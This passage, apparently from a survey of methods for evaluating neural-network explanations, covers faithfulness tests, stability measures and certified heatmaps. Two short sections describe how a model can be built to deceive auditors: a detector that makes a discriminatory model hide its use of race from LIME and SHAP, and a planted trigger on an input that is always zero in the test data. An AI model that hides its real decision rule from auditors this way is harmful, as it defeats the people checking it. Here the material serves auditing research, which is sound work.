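The gradient predicts the effects of the first two changes exactly but misses the effect of the third entirely. Integrated Gradients predicts the effect of the third correctly but greatly overestimates the effect of removing x1 alone. Neither method is more faithful overall, so a claim that a method is faithful needs to specify which changes it covers.

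The condition about training is harder to accept as part of the definition, because it would exclude almost every removal-based explanation of an ordinary classifier, even one that correctly predicted the classifier's scores for masked photographs.

### Pictures that look right

People's expectations cannot replace such predictions as a test of faithfulness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this with an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no network or training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like several kinds of saliency map and could mark the parts of an image that seemed relevant to the predicted class. Someone who chose between explanations by eye could therefore prefer one that contains no information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since a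 viewer who knows the predicted class can easily read the marked edges as reasons for it.

### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of a minimal requirement, that an explanation depend on what the network has learned. If it does, destroying what the network has learned should change the explanation. In the first test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the explanation map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

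Randomizing parts of the network changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but guided backpropagation maps, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much of the network was random. This fits Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation on a random network roughly reproduces the input image.

The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on how similarity was measured. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible in the explanations, and their absolute values still correlated with those of the original explanations. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which stay the same when the weights change.

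The second test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps from this network differed substantially from those of a normally trained one. For handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks because the background of these images is almost uniformly black. A network can memorise the labels only by using the strokes, so a faithful map would mark the strokes too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues more generally that the choice of task confounds the original tests. It used tasks whose images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, gradient and guided backpropagation maps both highlighted the relevant object and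 looked different from the maps of a random network, so both methods passed.

### What a changed map proves

A map can also change merely because it is noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that a common measure of similarity between images depends on their covariance, which is zero for unrelated noise. A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score on the randomization test. Gradient maps of ReLU networks look rather like noise, so the test favours them.

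Binder and colleagues' second objection is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a feature, nothing computed from their output can depend on it, whatever the weights above. A faithful map must therefore show the feature as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If the activations in one region are at least ten times those in another of the same size, and the stronger region's contribution to a unit with random weights is positive, their formula gives the weaker region at most about a 3% chance of matching that contribution.

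Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, and found that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, yet adding noise to it would improve its test result. They conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

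Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other makes a single comparison between the original network and a fully random one. It sorts a map's relevance values into a histogram, computes the histogram's entropy H, and reports

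(H for the random network − H for the original network) / H for the original network

A larger rise counts as better, on the assumption that a random network should produce a less orderly map.

They applied this second version to ten methods, using four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method ranked best in all four combinations, and a purely random map did not always rank last. The outputs of all ten methods changed at least somewhat, so all ten would pass if the test were scored only as pass or fail.

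Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the original test and its two variants, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average scores in their 16 settings were all between 0.52 and 0.74. Another weakness of the entropy version is that its histogram records how often each value occurs but not where. Shuffling the pixels of both maps would ruin them as explanations without changing the result.

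### Deletion and insertion

Other tests change the input but not the network. A deletion test removes features in order from most to least relevant, records the score after each step, and computes the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means the score fell early. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good. The table shows both areas for three rankings at (1, 1, 0). Removing a feature sets it to 0, and each curve's horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1.

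| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Deletion penalises the second ranking for putting x2 below an input that the network ignores, because the score falls only once both x1 and x2 are removed. Insertion does not, because x1 alone raises the score to 1. If removed inputs were set to 0.5 instead, the score would stay at 1 throughout and every ranking would tie on deletion.

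Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 most relevant regions of each with a blurred copy. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. So did guided backpropagation, even though it failed another test of faithfulness.

The two results may be compatible. Blurring a patch with many edges destroys more detail than blurring a patch of clear sky, and objects usually have more edges than their backgrounds. A map that only traces edges could therefore mark patches that matter to almost any image classifier. A good deletion result shows that the marked patches matter, but not that the map depends on this particular network.

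Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the images, and the original network's accuracy fell largely because the damaged images looked unlike its training images.

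### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most relevant pixels, say the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in favour of the map.

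They applied this to 18 ways of estimating relevance on three datasets, with five removal levels and five training runs each. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Only two variants clearly beat the random ranking, one that averages the squares of the noisy maps and one that takes their variance.

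Smaller experiments have supported the finding about Integrated Gradients. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels in the order Integrated Gradients ranked them did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 until 70% were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that the method did poorly on ROAR despite satisfying axioms such as completeness.

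But as in Shah and colleagues' retraining test, the accuracy is that of a new network, not the original, so *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more a guide to the dataset's key features than to a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when evidence is redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of it has been removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, which is another case of mask leakage.

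The shape of the mask also affects ROAR's results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of removing half of each photograph in a set of bird pictures, both chosen at random and without using any network. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when scattered pixels were removed, but only 28.2% when a single rectangle was removed. Because ROAR treats a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, it would rate the random rectangle far above the random pixels.

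This suggests that simply blurring a map could raise its score. Song and colleagues tested blurring on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three removal levels. It improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such confounds. The blurred map is computed from the original map alone, so it cannot contain more information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported a similar gain from smoothing one method's maps.

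Song and colleagues also proved that a map's score can improve even as the map loses all its information about the network. For example, suppose each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label depends only on the first. Some networks rely on the first pixel and others on the second, and a faithful map marks the pixel each network uses. Replacing every map with one that always marks the first pixel makes the maps identical for all networks, but it improves the average ROAR score because removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label.

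### Planted features

Researchers can test an attribution method by modifying a dataset so that they know which feature a network must use to reach high accuracy. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) does this in two steps. It first reassigns labels so that the original content of the images no longer predicts them well, then adds a local feature, such as a watermark, that does predict the new labels. A network can then reach high accuracy only by using the watermark, so an attribution should mark the components that the watermark changed.

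High accuracy proves that the network uses the watermark, but not how. If only one of two classes has a watermark, the watermark's absence is the evidence for the other class, and it isn't obvious which pixels a faithful map should mark in images without one. The network may also need only one corner of the watermark, in which case a map that marks the whole watermark includes pixels the network doesn't need.

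*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) assumes only that a feature is known to matter more in one model than in another. The benchmark trains models to meet this condition and checks whether the feature's attribution differs accordingly. Some widely used methods were more prone than others to false positives, marking features as more important than they were.

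*AttributionLab* (2023) goes furthest by making the whole setting synthetic. This gives the most certain ground truth, but the paper acknowledges that its settings may seem primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them. A method that fails in this setting has a definite fault, but one that succeeds could still fail on a large network, where features overlap and interact.

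### Suppressor variables

Knowing how the data arose does not always settle which features an explanation should mark. Let the label z be 1 or −1, and let η be random noise with a standard deviation of 3. A network receives two inputs:

x1 = z + η

x2 = η

The second input, x2, is noise that carries no information about the label. The first input, x1, allows only 63% accuracy on its own because noise obscures the signal, z. But x1 − x2 equals z, so a network that computes this difference is always right. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it helps only by cancelling noise in another variable.

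In *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe and colleagues warned brain researchers that a model may give a large weight to a measurement that has no statistical association with the brain activity of interest. Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* (2022). It counts relevance assigned to such a measurement, called a suppressor, as an error.

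Assigning relevance to x2 is a mistake when the goal is to find the source of a signal, but it is correct when the goal is to explain the network. The network's score changes whenever x2 changes, and setting x2 to its mean of 0 would reduce accuracy from 100% to 63%, so a map that left x2 blank would be unfaithful.

The same ambiguity affects an experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. They generated data with 16 features, of which four carried the signal, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the other twelve features first, the model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed high until only the four were left. They concluded that a test without retraining can reward a completely wrong ranking.

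However, their formula adds the same noise variable to all 16 features, with coefficients typically ten times as large as those of the signal. In general, a least-squares model will use the twelve "uninformative" features to estimate that noise and subtract it. These features are suppressors, and the original model did depend on them. Once they are deleted, a retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the remaining four features with one another. So deletion without retraining fairly measured the original model's dependence on the deleted features, while ROAR fairly measured how well the target could be predicted from the features that remained.

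### When methods disagree

Most users cannot retrain a network hundreds of times, so they may compare several explanations instead. Krishna and colleagues studied this practice in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists and defined measures of disagreement, such as the share of top-five features that two methods have in common, and whether those features have the same rank and sign. Popular methods often disagreed by these measures. Practitioners had no principled way to resolve the conflicts, and many relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

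Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju explain much of this disagreement in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). They show that eight common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the network with a linear model around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error. The paper also proves that no single method can be best in every neighbourhood.

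The example network shows how far this alone can separate them. All the figures below are correct for x1 at (1, 1, 0):

| Method | Where it compares the network with a linear model | Relevance of x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | infinitesimally close to the input | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | a cloud of noisy copies | 0.08 |
| Removing one input at a time | the input with x1 set to 0 | 0 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | every combination of removed inputs | 0.5 |
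| Integrated Gradients | the straight line from (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

Disagreement between two explanations shows that at least one is wrong only when they predict different effects of the same change on the same score. If one bank employee's SHAP software gives income a value of 0.3 and another's gives 0.1, with the same model, customer and baseline data, at least one figure is wrong. If their baselines differ, both may be right. A user who cannot tell which case applies can work out what each explanation predicts for one change, then make that change and run the network.

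Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that consistent results from several methods should increase our trust only if each method is already robust by itself, since all of them may be wrong together. At (1, 1, 0), for example, the gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation all give x1 and x2 zero relevance. Anyone who took these scores to show the effect of removing both inputs would wrongly conclude that there is none.

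### Transformers and language models

Researchers have applied these tests to newer models, where some of the same problems remain. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the weight randomisation test on a vision transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. The model's maps changed considerably when its weights were randomised, although one of the two correlation measures showed more similarity than the other. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. If Binder and colleagues are right, the test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

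*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses perturbation curves to test a method called CAGE, which measures both a prompt's direct influence on an answer and its influence through the text the model generates along the way. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, CAGE beat methods that score only direct influence in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. These comparisons combine two models, two datasets, five underlying attribution methods and two measures, so they are far from independent. The paper takes the results as evidence that CAGE better captures the models' causal reasoning. They show that CAGE is better at finding the parts of a prompt that change the output when altered, but the old doubts about unnatural inputs still apply.

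Free-form text is also difficult to test because a model can give the same answer in different words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures whether the new text keeps the meaning of the original sentence. One measure uses a second model to judge whether the new text entails the sentence, and another compares numerical representations of their meaning. The faithfulness gap is the similarity after keeping only the sentences that an explanation marks, minus the similarity after removing them, and it should be positive.

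When the language models explained their output by naming the sentences behind it, the gap was negative on the second measure, meaning that removing the named sentences preserved the original meaning better than keeping them did. This result confirms that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful for language models, as the edge detector showed for images. The paper's own method, which fits a separate model to the language model's behaviour, had positive gaps on both measures.

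The test can also miss relevant sentences. The passages were biographies, and a model may have learned enough about a person in training to produce the same statement after the sentence it relied on is removed.

### Finding faults in practice

An explanation that fails some of these tests may still help people find faults in a model. In the best-known example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) used heatmaps to examine an older type of image classifier, based on hand-designed features. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text naming their source, and the heatmaps suggested that the classifier relied on this text. Altering the images confirmed it. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the text was removed, and it labelled a picture of a car "horse" when the text was added.

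Results from user studies are more mixed. In *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim describes an experiment in which participants imagined working for a company that sold an animal classifier. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and said whether they would recommend the model and why. When the model had learned a spurious correlation, participants were unsure about the model mainly because the maps looked unexpected, which suggests that the maps helped. When the images were unlike the training data, participants were unsure mostly because the labels were wrong, and the maps added little.

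In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal measured understanding by asking people to predict a model's outputs before and after they saw explanations. They tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in very few cases. In one of these, LIME helped people predict a model's outputs on tabular data.

The horse tag and the snow behind the huskies were easy to recognise once a map had marked them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied harder cases in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to rely on a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for the blur. A heatmap can mark the relevant pixels, but a blurred background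 covers much of the image, and marking the blur looks much the same as marking the background's content.

They also found false alarms, in which attributions marked a spurious signal that the model did not rely on. A user who sees a suspicious region therefore needs to change it and check whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. If a map highlights nothing suspicious, the user has no region to test, so the map is poor evidence that the model is free of shortcuts.

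## Stability of the explanation

An explanation that changes for no visible reason is hard to trust. If a heatmap marks the snow in one photograph and the sky in a copy that looks identical, a user cannot tell which to believe. But researchers use the word "stability" for at least three properties, and an uninformative explanation can have any of them:

| What changes | What should stay the same | Uninformative explanation that passes |
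|---|---|---|
| the input, slightly | the explanation | the same heatmap for every image |
| the selected set, which gains extra features | the output | a set that already contains every feature |
| the network, through a new training run | the explanation | the same heatmap for every network |

A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful to the network. A program that marked the centre of every photograph would be perfectly stable under small changes to the input and under retraining, although it would never use the network. Stability can even count against an explanation. A saliency map fails Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests if it stays the same when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones.

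### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, searched for hard-to-see changes to a photograph that would change the heatmap but not the predicted class. They found such changes for several popular explanation methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The search resembles the one for an adversarial example, but it tries to change the heatmap instead of the label.

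The example network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), has the same weakness. Moving the input from (0.49, 0.5, 0) to (0.51, 0.5, 0) barely changes the score but makes every slope zero, so a saliency map would be blank.

*Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to the score's curvature. Over a short step, the gradient changes by roughly this curvature times the step's length. A strongly curved score can therefore stay almost constant while its gradient changes greatly, as with the small wave that Srinivas and Fleuret added to a training loss. Dombrowski and colleagues used this to make heatmaps resemble pictures they chose.

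A ReLU network bends only at the borders between its linear regions. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replacing each ReLU, for the purpose of the explanation, with a rounded version:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

A smaller β gives a rounder corner. With β = 10, the slope for x1 in the example changes only from 0.52 to 0.48 between the two inputs. The rounding also changes what the explanation describes. With β = 1, the slope at (1, 1, 0) would be 0.27, but the network's own slope there is 0.

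### Shifting every input by a constant

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2019) add the same constant to every input image and adjust the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. The new network gives each shifted image the same score that the old network gave the original, so they argue that the explanation should stay the same too.

Suppose we add 1 to x2 in the example network. The adjusted network is 1 − ReLU(2 − x1 − x2), and the input (0.3, 0.3, 0) becomes (0.3, 1.3, 0). Both networks give a score of 0.6, but some of the explanations differ:

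| Method | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 1.3, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) for both | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 1.3, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the input | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0 |

Gradient times input fails the test because of a fault in the method: it always treats the number 0 as absence, but where 0 falls depends on the encoding. The third row for Integrated Gradients does not show the same fault. In the shifted encoding, (0, 0, 0) stands for the original input (0, −1, 0), so keeping the same numbers as the baseline changes which input the explanation uses for comparison. The test mainly shows that a contribution can be interpreted only once the explainer has said what the baseline represents.

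### A model built to hide its bias

A developer who wants to mislead an auditor can change the model instead of the input. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognise the artificial inputs that both methods rely on, and built it into a discriminatory model. The model used a protected attribute such as race when the detector classified an input as real, and a harmless feature otherwise. LIME and SHAP then largely attributed the model's decisions to the harmless feature.

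These explanations could be stable without revealing the model's hidden rule. An auditor could repeat them many times, or on many similar applicants, and get the same reassuring answer. A better check would be to change only the protected attribute in real records and run the model again. As long as the changed records still pass as real, the hidden rule will change the model's output.

### When the network is unstable too

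An explanation can also change between nearby inputs because the network's behaviour changes. For example, a network with one ReLU unit can compute max(x1, x2), the larger of its two inputs. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). Both gradients are correct, because the score is 1 at both points but responds only to x1 at the first and only to x2 at the second. An explanation that was the same at both points would be wrong for at least one of them.

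This makes it hard to interpret a measure of stability on its own. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes a proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to divide the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal activity or in its class scores, since a network may process two similar inputs quite differently. But for max(x1, x2) the score does not change at all, so the ratio based on scores would be infinite for two correct explanations.

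In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the average similarity between the SHAP values of texts with the same label, even if the texts themselves are not close. They treat low similarity as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, but two film reviews can be favourable for different reasons, such as the acting in one and the music in the other. They acknowledge that their measure inherits noise from SHAP itself.

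LIME and many versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, so they can give different explanations for the same network and input. Conti and colleagues ran explainers 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. They treated each feature's relevance as a distribution and measured the separation between two features' distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which the top k features are all separated from one another by at least a chosen amount.

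For random forests, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's for every input in two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. On the first two datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical values every time. But Conti and colleagues kept the background data fixed, so their experiment does not measure how the values vary with the choice of baseline. A wrong ranking would also get the highest possible k if it never changed.

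If explanations still differ after enough sampling, we can test what each one predicts to find out whether the explanation or the network is unstable. With max(x1, x2), we could lower x1 slightly at the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). The score would fall at the first input and stay at 1 at the second, as the two gradients predict.

### Adding features to a selected set

Some explanations select a set of features and show that the network gives the same output when the rest are absent. Restoring some of the absent features can still change the output, though ideally it should not. Suppose a classifier labels the review "great cast, never boring" favourable, and gives the same label when it receives only the word "great". Restoring "boring" without "never" could change the label to unfavourable.

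This kind of stability is weaker than sufficiency, because it only requires that the output stay the same when features are restored to their actual values. Suppose the input to the example network is (0, 0, 0) and 0 also stands for absence. The empty set is then stable, since restoring any feature changes nothing, but it is not sufficient, because the output would be 1 if x1 were 1.

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) proves a relaxed form of this stability for models in which masking or restoring a feature changes the output by only a limited amount. Ordinary networks have no useful limit of this kind, so the paper constructs a smoothed classifier that has one. This classifier keeps each available feature with probability λ, runs the original classifier on the kept features, and averages the class scores over many draws.

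Restoring one feature can affect only the draws that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. If the class scores lie between 0 and 1, each average therefore changes by at most λ. Restoring r features changes it by at most rλ, even if the features interact. If the top class leads the next by a margin g, the answer cannot change as long as

r < g / (2λ)

With the largest possible margin of 1, the certificate covers any three added features when λ = 1/8 and none when λ = 1/2. A useful certificate thus requires the original classifier to work with most of its input missing, which tends to lower accuracy. The limit also does not grow with the size of the input, so covering three added features may be meaningful when the features are image patches, but not when they are pixels in an image of 50,000 pixels.

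The guarantee applies to any method of choosing the features, and Xue and colleagues obtained non-trivial guarantees for LIME and SHAP on image and language models. However, the guarantee holds for the smoothed classifier and not for the original, as with Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mismatch by using a weaker guarantee. It estimates how often the output stays the same when up to r features are restored at random. The method works on the original classifier, so accuracy need not fall. A standard statistical bound shows that 150 random additions are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.1, with 90% confidence. The paper also reports that mild smoothing can improve stability with a smaller loss of accuracy than the earlier certificates required. As with δ-relevant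 sets, a rare combination such as "great" and "boring" may still change the output.

### Certified heatmaps

Certificates can also cover the heatmap itself. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply randomised smoothing to each pixel of the map:

1. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and compute a heatmap for each.
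2. In each heatmap, label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Give a pixel its most common label if the evidence shows, with 99.9% confidence, that it would get that label in more than a share τ of noisy copies. Otherwise, abstain.

Every label that survives the third step stays the same for all changes to the image within a Euclidean radius of

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

with Φ⁻¹ as in Cohen and colleagues' formula. The default settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, give a radius of 0.15 × 0.67 ≈ 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this would allow about 650 of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph to change by one brightness step each. The alterations that made AlexNet answer "ostrich" were about 25 times as large.

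The certificate covers only whether a pixel belongs to the top K% of the smoothed map, not the size of its relevance. It also does not guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same within the radius. A pixel certified as "unimportant" reliably ranks low, but the network may still use it.

Anani and colleagues smooth the explanation rather than the classifier, so the classifier loses no accuracy. The heatmap, however, loses its gradations and has gaps wherever the method abstains. For most methods, larger radii produce more gaps. A stricter threshold also needs more computation. With 100 copies, no method had a single certified pixel at τ = 0.95, because even complete agreement among the copies would support a probability of only about 0.93 at the confidence level used.

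Anani and colleagues compared twelve explanation methods on up to five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs. For maps computed at the input, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. The other backpropagation methods, including Integrated Gradients, had almost none. Overlaying maps for different values of K recovered some of the lost detail. For one photograph of a fish, layer-wise relevance propagation marked the whole fish at K = 50% and its eye at K = 5%.

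In the same comparison, Anani and colleagues computed gradient and guided backpropagation maps at the last spatial layer of a ResNet-18. These maps had an almost constant grid pattern, so, like the constant heatmap, they scored extremely well on certification. However, in a test with four photographs arranged in a square, they were no better than chance at locating the photograph that contained the target class. They still did well on a deletion test. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting pixels in a grid disrupted the classifier without removing the relevant evidence, which would be another case of a mask's shape changing the output.

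### Certifying predictions does not certify explanations

A certificate for the network's answers does not also cover its explanations. In the example network, the answer stays "yes" throughout a region where the gradient drops to zero.

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove that two models can get identical results on every check that uses only a sample of inputs, their correct labels and the model's outputs, yet differ by any amount in how they respond to their inputs. Such checks include accuracy, calibration (whether stated probabilities match actual frequencies) and conformal coverage (how often a set of predicted answers contains the right one).

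The proof uses an input that is always 0 in the test data. In our example, let x3 be that input, and compare f with

f′(x) = f(x) − 5x3

The two networks give the same score to every test input, so no statistic computed from those scores can distinguish them. But the third components of their gradients differ by 5. If x3 becomes 1 after deployment, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, the score from f′ drops by 5 and its output changes from "yes" to "no". A planted trigger could have the same effect. Shakhovska and colleagues extend the result to input features that are almost always 0. In one check, the gap in conformal coverage stayed below 0.005, while the difference between explanations remained near 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

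They also list certified robustness among the checks that cannot detect the difference, which seems to be a mistake. A robustness certificate covers inputs near the test data as well as the test data themselves, so x3 can vary. At (1, 1, 0), the answer of f stays the same if each input changes by less than 0.75, but the answer of f′ can change once x3 reaches about 0.1. A correct certificate for f′ therefore cannot cover the larger radius. Anyone who thought of setting x3 to 1 could also detect the difference by querying f′, without access to its weights.

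Shakhovska and colleagues measure an explanation's fidelity by comparing the model's sensitivities with a reference profile, which requires already knowing how the model should respond to x3. Without that knowledge, a slope of −5 shows that f′ uses x3, but not whether it should.

### Retraining with correlated features

Two networks trained on the same data can reach the same answers by different routes, as Carter and colleagues found when one ResNet18's pixel subsets meant little to another. A preprint by three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argues that this makes some rankings of features impossible. They consider features that are strongly correlated, such as a borrower's income and ratio of debt to income, and ask for a ranking with three properties:

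- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking places it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

"Complete" here does not mean that the attributions add up to a difference in score. "Faithful" also has a narrower meaning than usual. A faithful explanation must agree with the attributions (usually average absolute SHAP values), whether or not those attributions describe the model correctly.

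A feature ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful if models from different training runs order the features differently. Suppose income has a higher attribution than the debt ratio in one model, and a lower one in another. A complete ranking must rank one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then rank income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, but its practical importance depends on how often training produces models that rank features differently. They argue that this is inevitable if two features play exactly symmetrical parts in the data and the training method treats them alike, because each must then rank higher half the time. Real features are rarely that symmetrical. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons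 between training runs. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2%. In a loan dataset, no correlated pair was unstable. Correlation therefore makes rankings unstable only when the features are also about equally important.

### How common the disagreement is

To estimate how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. On each, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, and varied only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was ranked in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable.

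The preprint's introduction describes this as a change in the "most important feature", but the survey did not measure that. A dataset counts even if the only swap is between two minor features. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could swap, which helps explain why the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The preprint argues that the true figure is probably higher, because 20 models can miss some unstable pairs, but it gives the survey's statistical power as 60% in one place and 32% in another.

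There is less evidence on neural networks. On the breast cancer data, 87% of all pairs were unstable across 20 small networks. To check whether SHAP's random sampling was responsible, Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times with different background data, and only 11% of pairs were unstable. This suggests that most of the variation came from differences between the networks, at least on this one small dataset.

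The preprint's remedy is to train many models, average each feature's attribution over them, and report a tie when the difference is not statistically significant. This gives up completeness for stability, and it can take many models. For the two measurements of tumour size, averaging over ten models did not help, and averaging over 25 reduced the rate of swaps only to 30%. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there may have been just one average to compute. The preprint's formula predicts a rate of about 14% for 50 models.

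### Explaining one fixed network

The impossibility result still allows a faithful explanation of a particular network, because that explanation need not hold for other networks. Caraker and colleagues recognise this when they distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models tends to learn. Their average serves the second purpose. For someone debugging a single model, they recommend reporting that model's own values with a warning.

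Averaging relevance across training runs can give a wrong explanation of any one network. Suppose x1 and x3 are always equal in the training data, and half of all training runs produce a network that uses only x1, while the other half produce one that uses only x3. Averaging gives the two inputs equal relevance, which is stable but false of every network. The separate explanations vary from run to run, but this variation accurately reflects differences between the networks.

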